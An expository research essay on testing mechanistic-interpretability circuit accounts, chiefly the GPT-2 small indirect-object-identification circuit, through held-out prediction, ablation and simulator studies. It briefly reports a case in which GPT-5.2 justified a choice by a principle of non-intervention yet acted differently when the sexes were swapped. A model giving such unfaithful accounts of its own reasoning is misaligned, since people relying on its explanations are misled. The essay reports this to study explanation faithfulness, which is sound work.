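# Testing circuit explanations of language models by held-out prediction

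## What is a circuit account, and what does the best-known one say?

A circuit account is a description, in words or a diagram, of how a few parts of a neural network produce one of its behaviours. It identifies the parts, how they connect, and what each one does. Circuit accounts come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. A trained language model is a very large collection of numbers with no explanation of what any of them is for, and a circuit account provides a small part of that explanation.

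People who write circuit accounts usually want to learn what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried, and where it will go wrong. A readable account can still fail at this because it is wrong or because it holds only for the sentences its authors looked at. Held-out prediction tests this directly. Someone uses the account to predict what the model will do on an input or under an intervention that played no part in writing it, and only then runs the model.

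The best-known circuit account explains how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary".

### Heads, the residual stream and logits

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. At every position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer adds its results to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers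 read whatever earlier layers have written. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, with a higher logit meaning a higher probability.

Two kinds of component write to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, while an attention head moves information from one position to another. The head computes a weight for each position up to the current one by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each of those positions. It then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a token when the token has a large weight.

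Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what information it moves. This matters for IOI because some heads in the circuit act by changing which positions other heads attend to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and head 6 of layer 9 is usually written 9.6, counting both from zero.

### Running a circuit by switching off the rest

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, defined a circuit as a computational subgraph made up of features, such as curve detectors, and the weights that link them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the IOI account, described a circuit with coarser parts. Its nodes are whole attention heads at particular token positions, and its edges are the interactions between those heads.

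A subgraph cannot run alone because its components need input from components outside it. So the experimenter runs the whole model and replaces the output of every component outside the circuit with a stand-in value. This is called ablation, and there are several ways to choose the value.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is the simplest choice but a rather arbitrary one, because later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but acknowledges that zero is arbitrary and repeats them with averages. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in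 *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this only slightly more principled than zero ablation.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it took on some other input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and means both push the model too far from activations that could really occur. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas repeated resampling averages the effects of many different activations, and the two can give different results in a nonlinear network.

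The reference set needs as much care as the method. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, but took their averages from sentences with three different names ("When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to"). Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have leaked part of the answer, because those sentences all repeat a name and the average would preserve that information. They also averaged within each sentence frame, so that each position always had the same grammatical role. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks an ablation method into six choices, including the type of component, the token positions and the replacement value, and finds that earlier projects had combined them in many different ways. One can therefore run a list of heads as a circuit only after fixing all six choices.

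The word "circuit" ends up covering quite different objects, and it helps to keep them apart:

- The full model is GPT-2 small as released.
- The extracted circuit is the same model with nearly all of its heads ablated. A program can compare its outputs with the full model's without anybody understanding either.
- The account is what a person reads. It cannot run at all, and somebody has to work out what it implies.

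Circuit accounts come in several forms. A labelled diagram shows groups of heads as boxes, with arrows for the information that passes between them. A prose narrative describes the same events in order and gives each group a purpose. A short algorithm lists only the steps, without the heads. These forms support different predictions. A reader can use the algorithm to derive an answer for a new sentence, but not to predict what happens if head 9.9 fails. The diagram helps somewhat in predicting the effect of that failure, though its arrows are rarely labelled with numbers.

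### The IOI task and the account of it

Every IOI sentence introduces two names, then repeats one of them as the subject of a second clause. The name that appears once is the indirect object (IO), which is the right answer. The repeated name is the subject (S), and S1 and S2 are its first and second mentions. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, which are fixed frames with slots for names, places and objects. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from hand-made lists of 20 common words. They used each template with the two names in either order.

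The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave IO a higher probability than S in 99.3% of them. At a difference of 3.56, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The account explains only the choice between the two names, but the mean probability of IO was 49%, so about half of the model's probability went to other tokens.

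The algorithm that Wang and colleagues attribute to the model has three steps:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They assign this work to 26 attention heads, in seven classes. Counted as pairs of a head and a token position, the circuit is 1.1% of the total. (Another abstract of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives 28 heads. The fuller text has 26, and the lists of heads in it add up to that number.)

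| Class | Heads | Position where they act | Claimed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | Record there that the preceding token was S |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Give the same signal by way of the token after S1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | Steer the Name Movers away from S |
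| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | Attend to IO and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | Take over if the Name Movers are out of action |

In the sentence about Mary and John, the Previous Token Heads record at "went", the token after the first "John", that "John" came just before. At the second "John", the Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first one and write its position. The Induction Heads provide much the same information indirectly. They match the second "John" to the record at "went", attend to "went", and write a second pointer to the first "John".

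The remaining steps happen at the last token, "to". The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" and copy the signal stored there into the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to both mentions of "John". The Name Movers therefore attend most to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The Negative Name Movers slightly reduce Mary's lead. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The Backup Name Movers normally do little, but they copy the name when an experimenter ablates the regular Name Movers, which makes the effect of an ablation harder to predict than the diagram suggests.

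### Where the account comes from

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the logits. They used path patching, which runs the model on an ordinary IOI sentence but replaces one head's output with its output on a three-name sentence, only along chosen routes to later components. If the logit difference drops sharply, that route matters. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on back to the early layers.

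The evidence is strongest at the output end of the circuit. The Name Movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the IO token. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time for all three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

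Further back the picture gets more complicated than the algorithm. The S-Inhibition Heads turn out to carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing the output of these heads with their output on altered sentences. With the right position and an unrelated name, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name and the wrong position it fell to −0.99, so that on average the model now preferred the subject. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried:

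logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position is 1 if the signal is the original and −1 if it is inverted, and name is 1, 0 or −1 for original, random or inverted. The mean error is 7% of the normal logit difference. So step 2 of the algorithm, "remove the duplicated name", mostly means avoiding a particular place in the sentence, which I doubt anyone would guess from its wording.

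The account of other parts is less thorough, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers left out some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time, and they could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do. The eight Backup Name Movers were chosen using an admittedly arbitrary cut-off, and their behavior varies. Four resemble the regular Name Movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the subject.

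A larger gap is that the circuit contains only attention heads, and the experiments leave every MLP running. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference went to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot do the task without them. The convention of leaving the MLPs running persists in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the 26 heads at their set positions and ablates all other head outputs.

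### Three criteria, and how the circuit did

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. F(M) is the mean logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) is that of the extracted circuit C.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit's performance on the task matches the model's, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, which is why people often say the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. That figure applies to only one ablation method. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the measure so that 0 stands for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. On that scale, the same 26 heads scored 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.644 under resample ablation, and 0.906 with replacement constants fitted to keep the output close to the full model's.

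**Completeness** means that the circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to give the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score but miss half of the mechanism. To detect such gaps, researchers can knock out the same components in the circuit C and the model M and check whether the two still agree. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖K means "with K knocked out".

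Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. Random subsets gave small gaps, as did knocking out one whole class at a time. They then searched greedily, adding the head that made the most difference at each step, and found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's entire logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes (one consisted of heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2), which made it hard to tell what the account was missing.

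**Minimality** requires every part of the circuit to matter. For each head v, there should be some set K such that, once K is removed, removing v as well makes a clear difference. Every head passed at a low threshold, 1% of the original logit difference. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely passed. With all the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers out, removing either head lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

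I think the comparison with a cruder circuit is the most informative of these results. Wang and colleagues built a naive version with half as many heads, leaving out the Backup and Negative Name Movers, among others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so someone judging by that criterion alone would pick the worse explanation. Random and class-by-class knockouts showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but under the greedy search both circuits had similarly large gaps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that the full circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

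### Why it reads so well

None of this has hurt the account's standing. *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, on interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's website, describes the circuit as maybe the third well-understood one in a real model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which tests its own method on GPT-2 small, still treats the heads' published roles as already settled.

The account is appealing partly because its labels, such as "Name Mover" and "S-Inhibition", briefly explain what the heads do, and a reader can follow them through the sentence from left to right. The task also contributes to the appeal, because Wang and colleagues picked IOI partly for its interpretable algorithm, so a readable explanation was available before they examined any heads.

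An account like this is also easy to retell slightly wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a description of the circuit by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The description is fluent and mostly right, but it credits the work to Anthropic (the lead authors were at Redwood Research). It also says that the S-Inhibition Heads suppress the subject's logit, whereas in the published account they change what the Name Movers attend to. Both versions end in "Mary", so checking them against the example sentence wouldn't reveal the discrepancy. They differ on what happens if someone cuts the route from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries. The published account implies that the subject loses most of its disadvantage, while GPT-5's version implies that the direct suppression should remain.

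Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching experiments support claims only about the distribution of prompts they used. The three-step algorithm does not state this limit. "Remove every name that occurs more than once" looks like a rule for any sentence, including one in which both names occur twice. The account does not help a reader predict the model's answer in the Mary and John example, because anyone who reads English already knows the answer. It helps with prediction only if readers who have it can correctly predict the model's behaviour on some other sentence, or under some intervention on the model, when readers without it cannot.

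## What must a circuit account predict to count as an explanation?

A circuit account counts as an explanation only if people who have read it can predict what the model will do in new cases better than people who haven't. The hardest parts of testing this are choosing the new cases and deciding what the people without the account may know.

### From stepping through a model to predicting it

The standard grew out of an older idea, that people understand a model when they can work out its output for themselves. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the output. He argues that long rule lists and deep decision trees can be less simulatable than a compact neural network. GPT-2 small has more than a hundred million parameters, far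 too many for a person to step through. A circuit account replaces the full calculation with one short enough to follow, but the shorter calculation may not give the same output.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea into experiments with people. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output "regardless of the true output", which includes predicting its mistakes. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the model's output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a chosen different output.

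Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed for variants of the second task, and one has since become common. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. Counterfactual simulation now usually means predicting the output after a change.

In a forward test for IOI, the reader might see "After Laura and Paul finished lunch, Paul handed the bill to" and predict which name the model prefers. In a counterfactual test, the reader might see the model's answer to the Mary and John sentence and predict whether mentioning Mary a second time would change it. A circuit account also permits tests that change the model itself, which Doshi-Velez and Kim did not list. For example, the reader can try to predict how ablating head 9.9 affects the logit difference.

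Hase and Bansal's results suggest that how well an explanation reads is a poor measure of its usefulness. Thirty-two trained undergraduates predicted the outputs of two classifiers, one for movie reviews and one for income records, before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods. Only two of the twenty comparisons in the main results were statistically significant. One method raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points, and another raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 10 points. With twenty comparisons at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance, so even these results are tentative. The students also rated the explanations for quality, and their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped. These explanations concerned single classifications, and circuit accounts may behave differently, but the study gives no reason to judge circuit accounts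 by how good they seem.

### Predictive gain

Predictive gain is the simulator's accuracy with the account minus its accuracy without it. The simulator is the person, program or language model that makes the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures the difference in two phases. The simulator first predicts from the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. It then predicts again from the same material plus the explanation.

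The subtraction is necessary because a simulator can be right for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) identifies two such cases. This can happen when the simulator could have guessed the output from the input alone, or when the explanation restates the output. The IOI account has similar problems. Readers can guess "Mary" without it, and on an ordinary IOI sentence the three-step algorithm always yields IO, as the one-line rule "always IO" would. So on the original templates, the algorithm's gain over that rule is zero whatever the model does.

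There is also hardly anything to gain there. On Wang and colleagues' sentences, "always IO" makes only about seven errors per thousand. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allow for the limited room by dividing the gain by the baseline's error rate:

share of baseline errors removed = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means that the explanation makes predictions worse. The measure becomes noisy when the baseline makes few errors. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions to test 18 language models' explanations of their own answers. The raw gain was between 3.8 and 10.8 points, or between 11% and 36.5% of the baseline's errors.

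A gain of zero can mean that the account adds nothing, or that the model is already so predictable that no account could add much. *Self-CTRL* (2026) encountered the second problem when it trained language models to make their behaviour and their stated rules agree. Training the behaviour to fit the rules raised the accuracy of a simulator that never saw the rules from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less for the rules to add. Because predictability varies, gains are hard to compare across models or sets of prompts.

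### An invented example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an experimenter runs a model on 1,000 prompts that are harder than the usual IOI sentences. The model prefers IO on 900 of them and S on 100, so predicting IO every time would be 90% accurate.

A reader with account A correctly predicts 880 of the 900 IO answers and 60 of the 100 S answers, or 94% overall, 4 points more than the baseline. The account reduces errors by 40%, from the baseline's 100 to 60.

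A reader with account B correctly predicts 895 of the IO answers and 5 of the S answers. The total is 900, or 90%, which is the same as always predicting IO, so the gain is zero. Account B may read just as well as account A, and 90% would sound respectable to anyone who didn't know the baseline. The account does carry some information, because the reader predicts S ten times and is right five times, although S makes up only a tenth of the answers. But the other five predictions of S are wrong, and "always IO" would have got those answers right.

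The accounts discussed so far give an answer for every prompt, but others imply nothing about some prompts, and researchers disagree about how to handle those cases. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input so that very narrow explanations would not have an advantage. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) instead excludes inputs for which the explanation implies no answer, scores precision on the rest, and separately measures how widely the explanation applies.

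Two more invented accounts show why neither number is enough. Account C makes predictions for only 50 prompts, always predicts S, and is right 48 times. Account D makes predictions for 500 prompts, always predicts IO, and is right 495 times. Where an account makes no prediction, the table uses the baseline's prediction, IO.

| Account | Prompts with a prediction | Right where there is one | Accuracy with gaps filled | Gain |
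|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("always IO") | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | – |
| A | 1,000 | 94% | 94% | 4 points |
| B | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| C | 50 | 96% | 94.6% | 4.6 points |
| D | 500 | 99% | 90% | 0 |

Account D has the highest precision but adds no value, because it only repeats the baseline. The largest gain comes from Account C, even though it covers only 5% of the prompts, because it makes predictions where the baseline is wrong.

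A published gain means little unless the mix of answers is also reported, because the mix affects these numbers a great deal. If the experimenter kept only 100 of the IO prompts alongside the 100 S prompts, and the readers' hit rates stayed the same, "always IO" would score 50%, account A about 79% and account B about 52%. Account A's gain would rise from 4 points to 29 with no change in the account. Hase and Bansal balanced their data by whether the model was right, so that guessing the true answer would not help.

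"Always IO" is also a weak baseline. Hase and Bansal let people study examples of the model's outputs before they saw any explanations. The equivalent baseline here would be a reader who has seen some prompts with the model's answers but not the account. If that reader scored 93%, account A's gain would shrink to one percentage point.

### Five grades of held-out data

How demanding a held-out test is depends on how the new cases differ from the ones used to develop the account. There are five grades worth distinguishing, but they don't form a strict order, because some change the prompt, one changes the model's internals, and one uses a different model.

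The weakest held-out test fills the same template with different names, places and objects. An account that passes probably doesn't depend on a few particular words, but it could still depend on the template. In the original IOI sentences, the subject's second mention is always the most recent name, so "output the name that was not mentioned last" and "remove the duplicated name" give the same answers whatever names are used.

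Testing a circuit account on new templates can distinguish between explanations that fit the original data equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imagined model that translates into Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. A neuron that triggers the masculine "el" might be detecting doctors or detecting men, and that data cannot settle which, but a sentence about a male teacher would. An account that passes on new templates has survived this kind of check only for the structures tested, and whoever chose them may have unwittingly favoured structures that suit the account.

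Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran a version of this test on 270 small transformers. The models learned to classify strings of parentheses from training data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. Every model got at least 99% right on familiar data, but they differed on strings such as "))((())(", where the rules disagree. High accuracy on familiar data could not have predicted these differences. Li and colleagues instead used each model's attention on familiar strings alone to predict which rule it would follow on the new ones. Models with heads that tracked nesting usually followed the nesting rule.

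How far to move from the original prompts is a matter of judgement. Mayne and colleagues criticize tests that change one concept at a time, because they miss interactions, and tests that insert random words, because the results are often incoherent. But if a prompt changes too much, predicting the answer can require information that the explanation doesn't contain. In their example, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains its answer by comparing the two weights. To predict its answer about a pea and a dollar bill, the simulator would need to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. An IOI test with very rare names could fail in the same way if GPT-2 small doesn't process them as names, since the account doesn't imply that it would.

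Testing on naturally occurring text from a corpus removes the experimenter's control over the wording. Passing this test suggests that the account covers the behaviour in ordinary writing, and the search for suitable passages also shows how often the conditions for the behaviour arise. Someone still has to decide which passages count as examples of the task, without looking at the model's answers. If most of the passages are easy, "always IO" will again predict those answers well.

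None of these three grades tests the claims about heads. A reader with only the three-step algorithm could pass all of them even if everything in the account about Name Movers were false. New ablations test those claims directly, because the reader has to predict how much the logit difference changes when an experimenter disables a part or cuts a connection. Li and colleagues note that interpretability researchers often predict the effects of such interventions but rarely predict outputs on unseen inputs. Correct predictions support the account of what each part does, but only for the ablation method and prompts in the experiment. Ablation predictions also need their own baseline. The account places 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads outside the circuit, so if it is right, "little change" should be a good guess for most heads.

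The remaining grade tests the account on another model. Head 9.9 in one network has no particular relation to head 9.9 in another, so only the algorithm or the types of head can carry over. If they do, it suggests that training tends to produce this solution. A failure wouldn't count against the account of GPT-2 small unless it was presented as general.

### A protocol

A fair test of a circuit account needs six steps, and the order matters.

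1. **Turn the account into a rule.** For every input, the rule must yield an answer or "no prediction". If both names in a sentence occur twice, the three-step IOI algorithm removes both and has nothing left to output, so the result is "no prediction" unless the authors add a tie-break. Vaguer accounts cause arguments. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, people disagreed about whether an explanation that compares lifespans implies an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" when it gives neither animal's lifespan. The paper's remedy was to ask whether the explanation logically entails an answer. The person applying the rule should not be the author, who may know things that the account leaves out. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems propose scientific mechanisms, gives each written hypothesis to a separate language model that has seen none of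 the data, for exactly this reason. (Language models have their own problems as simulators.)

2. **State the scope.** The authors should name the model, the kinds of prompt, the behaviour to predict and, for interventions, the ablation method. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that people may stretch mechanistic interpretations beyond the evidence for them, and a written scope makes the stretching visible. It also prevents the authors from narrowing the claim after a failure.

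3. **Fix the predictions before running the model.** Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, meaning that a test could in principle prove them wrong. The IOI account is slippery on this point because of the Backup Name Movers. If ablating the Name Movers lowers the logit difference sharply, a reader can say that the Name Movers did the work. If it barely moves, the reader can say that the backups took over. Only a number or a range written down beforehand can turn out to be wrong.

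4. **Count right, wrong and silent cases separately.** A wrong prediction usually does more harm than silence, since silence leaves the reader free to fall back on the baseline. Mayne and colleagues found that between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five of their simulators to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, justified letting a car hit four men, rather than swerve into four women, by a principle of not intervening. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved. An average gain can be positive and still hide cases like this.

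5. **Report a baseline and an interval.** Both predictors face the same prompts, so only the prompts where exactly one of them is right affect the gain. For account A there are 80: it is right on 60 that "always IO" gets wrong, and wrong on 20 that "always IO" gets right. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 5.7 points. With 100 prompts in the same proportions, the interval would run from −1.5 to 9.5, so the experimenter could not rule out a gain of zero. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful when many share a template. A thousand prompts from ten templates are closer to ten observations than to a thousand for a claim about new templates, and the interval should come from resampling whole templates.

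6. **After repairing the account, use a new test set.** Once the authors have seen which predictions failed, they can add exceptions until the account fits every one. The original test prompts have then become part of the evidence behind the account, and a better score on them no longer tells anyone about new cases.

### A competition that scores predictions

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that follows some of these rules. Each entry is a program that receives an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a language model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem, such as renaming the variables or adding an irrelevant detail. The program must predict whether the model's success is robust or whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions. The organizers determine the right answer by running the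 model, and they exclude cases with unclear results.

The test data is well protected. Entries run on the organizers' servers without internet access, and the organizers limit the number of submissions. The test set has 30 private problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases, and the organizers plan to report bootstrap intervals. In terms of the grades above, the test uses new problems but no new types of model, because every type in the private test set also appears in the public validation data.

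The challenge scores how accurately entrants predict unseen behaviour but doesn't score human-readable interpretations, so a classifier that nobody understands could win. Entrants may use the model's weights and activations, but also its token probabilities or any other black-box statistic. They must submit a short technical report, which the organizers use to check compliance with the rules, not to rank entries.

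The organizers' preliminary baselines make that a realistic prospect. On a sample of the data, a classifier trained on the model's internal representations reached 58% accuracy, and one that used signals of the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69%. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error are about 8 and 10 points, so it is uncertain which classifier is better. The organizers planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026. To enter a circuit account, somebody would first have to turn it into a program. The account's predictive gain would be that program's accuracy minus the accuracy of the best classifier built without the account.

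## Who makes the predictions, and can they succeed without using the account?

Predictive gain depends on the simulator as well as the account. The simulator can be a person, a language model, or a program written from the account. These differ in cost, and even more in prior knowledge. An account may greatly improve a newcomer's predictions without improving an expert's, and a simulator that can already predict the answer will be right whichever account it is given.

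### People

People are the obvious choice to make the predictions, since a circuit account is supposed to help people understand the model. Hase and Bansal show how much work a careful human test takes. In their forward test, each student studied 16 inputs with the correct labels and the classifier's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then restudied the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and again predicted the outputs for the same new inputs.

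Students earned $15 an hour and gave 2,166 responses. Before seeing explanations, they were right 62.7% of the time on movie reviews and 70.7% on income records. The table shows how much their accuracy changed afterwards, in percentage points with 95% intervals, for the forward and counterfactual tests combined.

| Method | What the student saw | Reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for the most important words or fields | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
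| Anchor | A rule under which the output rarely changes | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision Boundary | A series of edits that flips the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | All of the above | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

The intervals are so wide that a study of this size couldn't detect a real gain of 4 points. The design also has a small flaw. Nobody saw the examples a second time without explanations, so some of any improvement could come from the extra study time. Still, the results fit earlier findings. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study in which highlighting the relevant parts of an image also didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about it.

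In a more recent study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used explanations that language models write for their own answers. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. With GPT-4's explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth count the two-point gain in accuracy as an improvement, but they give no uncertainty interval for it, and confidence rose far more than the gain would justify. Some explanations led people away from correct predictions. One volunteer read that mail carriers' work is less dangerous than some other jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

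People can also predict from what they already know about the world instead of from the explanation, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that this is hard to prevent. If a group of people predicts better with an account than without it, that is good evidence that similar people can use it. None of these studies tested a circuit account, though, and recruiting for such a study would be harder because participants would need to know what an attention head is.

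### A language model that predicts neurons

Language models are much cheaper than people as predictors. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for about $7.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of a language model as a simulator. It studied single neurons, the units inside an MLP, in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 read passages labeled with a neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used the explanation to guess the activation at each token of a set of passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between the guessed and real activations.

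OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that the vast majority of the 307,200 explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but according to the announcement, even these could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because they describe only a correlation.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron activates on certain strings and no others. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of the strings that fitted its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the strings that activated the neuron.

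The original score missed these errors because it used only ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron activates on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of that explanation is wrong, but the error shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If p is the share of passages that contain it, the chance of this is

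1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the faulty explanation goes undetected 99.5% of the time. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a similar bias towards explanations that are too broad. The explanation "the word stop" can score highly for a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

Later methods changed the prediction task. In detection scoring, for example, a language model judges whether a whole passage activates the unit, which is easier and needs only a small model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* extended automated explanation from neurons to features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons. According to OpenAI's notes on the code, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, the team had mistakenly run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original, so the explanations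 were based on slightly wrong activations.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations predict what happens when someone changes the neurons. If neurons explained as representing years really do represent them, then running the model on "The year after 2023 is" with those neurons set to the values they had for 2000 should make it answer 2001. On most of the tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random.

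### The shortcut hypothesis

When the task is to predict a model's answer, a language model can often work out the answer itself, without using the account. This was less of a problem for Bills and colleagues' simulator, which had to predict neuron activations that nobody could know from reading the passage alone.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined how often this happens. They repeated and extended the ConSim experiments, in which a language model learns about a text classifier from a prompt and then predicts its output on new texts. The classifiers sorted news stories by topic, biographies by profession, and reviews and messages by sentiment or emotion. The main simulator was Qwen-3.5-9B, and three other models of similar size served as checks. Seven kinds of prompt gave the simulator different information:

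| Prompt | Concepts that matter for each class | Examples with the classifier's outputs | Explanations of those examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | – | – | – |
| B2 | – | Yes | – |
| C1 | Yes | – | – |
| C2 | Yes | Yes | – |
| C3 | Yes | Yes | The concepts involved |
| A | – | Yes | The importance of each word |
| R | – | Yes | A written justification |

Every prompt described the task and named the classes. None included an explanation of the text to be classified, since the explanation could give away the output. B1 is the baseline for C1, and B2 is the baseline for the others.

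The shortcut hypothesis is that the simulator mostly solves the classification task itself and the explanations change its predictions only a little. Several results support it. Predictions under any two kinds of prompt matched 77% to 90% of the time, even when one prompt was B1, which contains no information about the classifier. For three of the four simulators, explanations of concepts generally added only one to three points. Word importance gave a significant gain for only one simulator, and written justifications did so for none. With Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest simulator, every kind of explanation lowered the score.

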